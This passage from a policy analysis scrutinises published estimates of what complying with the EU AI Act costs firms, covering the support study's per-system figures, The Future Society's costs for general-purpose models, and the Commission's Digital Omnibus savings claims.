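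This was a better argument than the 35% figure. If ordinary software counts as AI, a forecast of AI spending is too small a base, and even counting all of it could miss some of the cost. Not all the examples work. A bank's tool for finding customer files isn't high-risk just because a bank uses it, since the high-risk use listed in that area is credit scoring. But the school's macro was a problem in the draft. The adopted Act largely removes it by dropping the list of techniques and, in recital 12, excluding systems that only follow rules written by people.

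Barczentewicz and Mueller also note that firms outside the high-risk category will have to study the law to be sure they are outside it. That cost is probably small for each firm, but many firms would pay it, and neither total includes it.

### €400,000 for a small firm

Mueller's figure for small firms has a better basis than his €31 billion, though he applied it to the wrong size of firm. He wrote that a business with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that its own numbers were different, and guessed that he had added the maximum set-up cost of €330,000 to a year's upkeep of €71,400. But Renda and colleagues do the same addition in the study, and give a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm of 100 people without a QMS, and €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm of 50.

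The Commission official who answered Mueller also made errors. The official attributed the support study to the European Investment Bank, according to Tech Monitor, and called the €400,000 a "truly exceptional case" because most of the firms concerned already have a QMS and so would face no additional costs. But the study gives one-off costs of well over €100,000 even for a 100-person firm that already has a QMS, if it needs a notified body.

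The more serious objection to the €400,000 is that most providers in the Annex III areas can assess themselves. Without the audits and the notified body's review, the study's formula gives a first-year cost of €156,000 to €231,000 for a firm of 50 that has no QMS. That is well below Mueller's figure but more than twenty times the €6,000 to €7,000 the Commission uses to test the effects on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The Commission compares the smaller amount with an average SME's value added of €174,000 a year and concludes that the Act would not create a barrier to entry. That conclusion does not follow for a firm that has to set up a QMS. Mueller replied to the official that assuming firms already have a QMS favours incumbents, and he has a point about new companies.

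The claim that the Act would take 40% of a small firm's profits is based on the €400,000 figure. The German MEP Axel Voss (2022) assumes a turnover of €10 million and a margin of 10%, which give a profit of €1 million, of which €400,000 is 40%. Voss calls this turnover the average for a European SME, which is inconsistent with average value added of €174,000. In Mueller's version, €10 million was the upper limit for a small business. The calculation also counts the set-up costs in a single year. From the second year on, upkeep of €71,400 would take about 7% of the same profit. But for a firm with a tenth of the turnover, the first-year cost would exceed its profit even if it assessed itself.

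These numbers were still in use in 2026. In an article arguing for lighter rules on AI in machines, medical devices and radio equipment, Bonefeld-Dahl cites the support study for an initial cost of €320,000 or more for a firm of 50 people. She presents as a minimum what is the top of the study's range for a firm without a QMS. The study's costs are much lower for firms that already have one, as many in those sectors do. She also repeats the figures of 40% of profits and a 20% fall in investment.

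### The €52,000 system

Another figure in circulation is €52,000 a year for each high-risk system. SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics 2026* lists it beside the €29,277 but does not explain how either was calculated. It most likely comes from the support study too, since €29,277 of compliance costs plus €23,000 for a type examination is €52,277. If so, "a year" is wrong, because the €23,000 is the price of certifying a product once.

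## Later estimates: general-purpose models and the Digital Omnibus savings

The 2021 documents do not estimate the cost of complying with the duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, because legislators added those duties during the negotiations. The evidence since then is thin. One estimate with a full method comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, which The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, published in December 2023, before the text was final. It puts the cost of complying with Article 28b of Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under discussion, at 0.07% to 1.34% of a developer's investment in a model.

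### Developers of large models

The Future Society started by estimating the cost of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. It assumed 25,000 chips at $12,500 each and added other hardware, electricity and a year of labour, for a total of €457 million. For models of other sizes, it scaled hardware and energy costs in proportion to training compute and kept labour at €41 million.

The Future Society then added the cost of compliance. It assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend three months evaluating a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. Outside experts would charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month. It expected 10% of the smallest models and 90% of the largest to fail this outside evaluation and need a second one. The euro totals below are the sums of its cost items.

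| Training compute (operations) | Investment | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and QMS | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €483,000 | €137,948 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €507,500 | €160,939 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
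| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Several of The Future Society's assumptions push its cost estimate up, as do two apparent misreadings of the 2021 figures, even though it wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models and a low result suited its case. It allows €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation, a range that fits the support study's €29,277 for all five requirements together, not its €4,390 for documentation alone. Its €330,000 for a quality management system (QMS) matches the study's maximum for a 100-person firm without an existing QMS, which already includes audits and the paperwork for one product. The adopted Act doesn't require model providers to have a QMS.

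However, the estimate has no separate amount for copyright compliance, the summary of training content, incident reporting, cybersecurity or measures to reduce the risks that an evaluation finds. Reducing those risks could be expensive. The result is better read as a cautious estimate of the cost of some of the duties than as an upper bound, which is what The Future Society calls it.

The percentages also depend on counting the full purchase price of the chips, which make up most of the hardware cost and which a developer can reuse for its next model. Compliance for GPT-4 would cost about 2.4% of the spending on labour and energy alone, ten times the published share. That is still small for a company of OpenAI's size. If compliance cost ten times the estimate, it would come to about 4% of the full investment in a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic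 risk.

In late 2023 The Future Society counted two private-sector models above that threshold, and developers have trained many more since. At The Future Society's estimated cost per model, developers would spend roughly €100 million to €140 million in total on compliance for 100 new models in one year.

Developers also have no official standard to follow. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for GPAI models. The Commission points developers to the GPAI Code of Practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

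### Firms that modify a model

None of these prices applies to a small firm that adapts someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat such a firm as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For GPT-4, a third would be about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or some €135 million of hardware and energy at The Future Society's prices. A small firm could exceed the threshold only by modifying a much smaller model, and its duties would then cover only the modification.

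Bonefeld-Dahl gives the example of a large carmaker whose employees create 300 apps a week on an internal AI platform. She writes that the Act could make each app a new generative AI model that needs its own documentation. This is very unlikely under the Commission's rule of thumb, because building an app on a model normally involves little or no training. An app that ranked job applicants, for example, could still be a high-risk system, but the carmaker would then have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems rather than those for models.

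A small firm that trains its own GPAI model below the systemic-risk threshold mainly has to disclose information. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (2023) expected disclosure duties of this kind to have "minimal marginal compliance cost", though it was judging its own proposal for the Act. A minimal cost is plausible for a firm that kept good records during training, but less so for one that has to reconstruct where its data came from.

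### The Omnibus savings, measure by measure

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document*, dated 19 November 2025, estimates that the Digital Omnibus amendments to the AI Act would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year.

| Measure | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Later dates for the high-risk duties | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
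| No AI literacy duty for firms | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| No registration of systems exempted from the high-risk category | 1,485 firms × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 |
| Central supervision of some systems built on GPAI models | 62 posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

The last saving goes to national authorities, which leaves up to about €429 million for businesses. More than half of that is saved on AI literacy. Of the 1.65 million firms with at least ten employees, 13.5% use AI, and the Commission assumed that each of those would save €1,000.

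Little evidence supports the €1,000 figure. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had promised, under the AI Pact, to apply parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. Most of the Act did not yet apply, but the literacy duty did, so firms could report what it had already cost them. Just over half of those who answered said the duty had cost them extra because they were unsure what it required. Asked for a yearly amount, 36% chose up to €10,000, 17% chose €10,000 to €50,000, and 8% chose more than €100,000. The firms that gave an amount averaged about €27,000, if each band is counted at its midpoint and the top one at €100,000.

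The Commission lowered the figure to €1,000 because large companies were overrepresented among the respondents and because firms train their staff anyway. Nearly half the respondents had more than 750 employees, so a large cut was reasonable, but neither reason supports €1,000 in particular. Each €100 change in the figure changes the total by €22 million. The count also omits firms with fewer than ten employees, although the duty covers them.

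The estimated saving from later dates comes from the same survey, but here firms were guessing about the future. The Commission asked how much more the high-risk duties would cost without harmonised standards. Of the respondents, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and 40% gave no number. The Commission's average of 34% can be reproduced only by counting that last 40% as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is 57% and the saving rises to between €113 million and €340 million. The exact percentages fit either 15 or 30 respondents, so the Commission based a saving of up to €204 million a year on numbers from either nine or 18 companies.

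The Commission assumed that each small mid-cap with a high-risk system would save €2,000, a quarter of what documentation and user information cost in the 2021 study. It says there are 38,000 small mid-caps, 41% of them use AI, a third of those also develop it, and 10% of the developers have high-risk systems. These figures give about 520 firms, but the Commission uses 1,250. It probably left out the 41%, since doing so gives 1,267. With 520 firms, the total saving is about €1 million.

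Eunews (2025) attributed savings of at least €225 million a year to simpler technical documentation for SMEs and small mid-caps, ninety times the Commission's figure for the mid-cap relief. That amount matches the sum of the mid-cap and literacy savings, €225.25 million, so nearly all of it appears to come from AI literacy.

The Commission did not estimate the savings from the measure that could matter most to small firms. It proposed to extend the simplified quality management system (QMS) from firms with fewer than ten employees to all SMEs, and estimated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit. If each saved €10,000, the total would be €70 million. But the Commission had no baseline for calculating the savings because it had treated the cost of a QMS as zero in 2021.

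### Why the savings rival the 2021 forecast

The saving of up to €429 million a year mostly covers different costs from the Commission's 2021 forecast, which put firms' compliance with the whole high-risk regime at €100 million to €500 million. The AI literacy requirement was not in the original proposal, and it applies to AI of every risk level. Firms would face the €68 million to €204 million on top of the forecast if the rules applied before the standards were ready, but not otherwise. Only the €2.5 million saving for small mid-caps reduces a cost that the Commission counted in 2021, and it lowers the forecast by 0.5% to 2.5%.

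The Commission reused that forecast without updating it, although it now prices an hour of work in the information sector at €40, compared with €32 in the support study. At €40, the study's estimate of €29,277 per unit would rise to about €35,200, because the €23,777 of staff costs would increase by a quarter and the €5,500 of outside purchases would not change. The Commission also concedes that it has "no reliable calculations" of what the existing Act costs businesses.

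### Saved or postponed

Delaying the duties saves firms some costs and postpones others. On the support study's figures, a 100-person firm that assesses its own CV-sorting tool saves about €83,000, the cost of paying an employee to keep its QMS up to date for 16 months. It still has to set up the QMS later. A firm that had already prepared for August 2026 does not recover what it spent. The delay also lets more systems reach the market before the duties begin and benefit from the exemption for existing designs.

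The Commission's estimate includes none of this. It covers only the extra cost of working without standards, and that saving ends when the standards arrive or the rules apply, whichever comes first. Under the proposal, all the rules would have applied by August 2028 at the latest, so the saving would have ended by then. Yet the Commission's total for the period to 2029 includes three full years of it.

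### The €5 billion

That total is the "up to €5 billion" in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). It covers changes to EU rules on data, cookies and cybersecurity as well as AI. The staff working document puts total yearly savings for businesses at no more than €1,336 million. Three years of these, plus €1,044 million in one-off savings, give €5,051 million. The AI Act amendments account for €1,288 million of this, about a quarter, and fewer cookie banners for nearly half. If the saving from delaying the high-risk rules lasted one year instead of three, the AI part would fall to about €880 million and the whole package to €4.6 billion.

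The Commission's factsheet, *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions* (2025), gives the €5 billion as a combined figure for data, cybersecurity and AI rules. Others have linked it to only one part. The German AI Association (2026), in a statement on the AI proposal, cites it as evidence of the burden that implementing the AI Act places on smaller firms. In The Parliament Magazine's *Q&A*, an interviewee links the figure to the single system for reporting incidents, which the Commission expects to save businesses €41.5 million a year.

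### No impact assessment, and a different law

The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment for the AI proposal because it considered the amendments technical. In its March 2026 briefing, the European Parliamentary Research Service points out that the Commission's guidance requires one whenever there is a choice between policy options. There was such a choice, since Parliament and the Council later preferred fixed dates to the Commission's flexible ones, and a full assessment would have compared the two.

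Critics also dispute that the changes were technical. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued that they went far beyond targeted changes, and the EU's data protection authorities opposed ending both the literacy duty and the registration requirement for exempted systems. The Commission answered that the requirements for each level of risk would stay the same. It accepted that later dates could delay the protection of fundamental rights, but called this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely costly.

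*A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for Parliament's internal market committee, separates cuts in paperwork from changes to safeguards. The distinction matters for registration. A provider would have saved about €100 by not registering, but authorities and the public would have lost the record of which systems providers had decided were exempt.

Parliament and the Council then kept lighter versions of the literacy and registration duties, which removed much of the basis for the savings. An unknown part of the €222.75 million is therefore lost. If firms spend as much on literacy as before, the yearly saving for businesses falls from €293–429 million to about €71–207 million, nearly all of it from the delay. Because the dates are now fixed, the saving from the delay depends on the missing standards being ready by December 2027. Other changes in the adopted law, such as the narrower definition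 of a safety component and the separate treatment of machinery, were not in the Commission's calculation and could save some firms more than the measures the Commission priced.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time. That is nearly right for the savings that were estimated in money, but less accurate for the simplified quality management system, which was kept for SMEs without partner or linked enterprises.

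### DIGITALEUROPE's €3.3 billion

In the article with the carmaker example, Bonefeld-Dahl puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. She takes the figure from DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025) and does not explain how the association calculated it. It is close to the roughly €3 billion that the Commission reached in 2021 before it narrowed the calculation to high-risk AI, but that may be a coincidence.

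The yearly figure of €3.3 billion does not fit her own costs per firm. She writes that a company of 50 people with a high-risk product would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The staff working document's assumptions imply about 7,400 providers of high-risk systems. If all of them paid her initial costs in the same year, the total would be €2.4 billion to €4.5 billion. In later years it would be at most €1.1 billion. A cost of €3.3 billion is therefore plausible for the first year, but not for every year unless there are about three times as many providers as the Commission assumes. Firms also cannot be paying it now for the high-risk duties, which do not yet apply.

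About two thirds of the €600,000 "initial" cost recurs every year. Bonefeld-Dahl's source note lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. In a joint industry statement, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) traces the same total to a 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association, and describes the personnel cost as yearly. The recurring costs therefore come to €400,000 a year, which contradicts Bonefeld-Dahl's maximum of €150,000 a year after the initial cost.

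Bonefeld-Dahl also describes a cost that none of the totals include. Animals kept setting off the safety light barriers at a manufacturer's plant and stopping production at night, so the company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects. It abandoned the project after assessing the Act's requirements, although one of the requirements it listed, the data protection impact assessment, comes from data protection law rather than the Act. Bonefeld-Dahl gives no figure for the company's losses, but the lost production could easily have cost it more than the paperwork would have.
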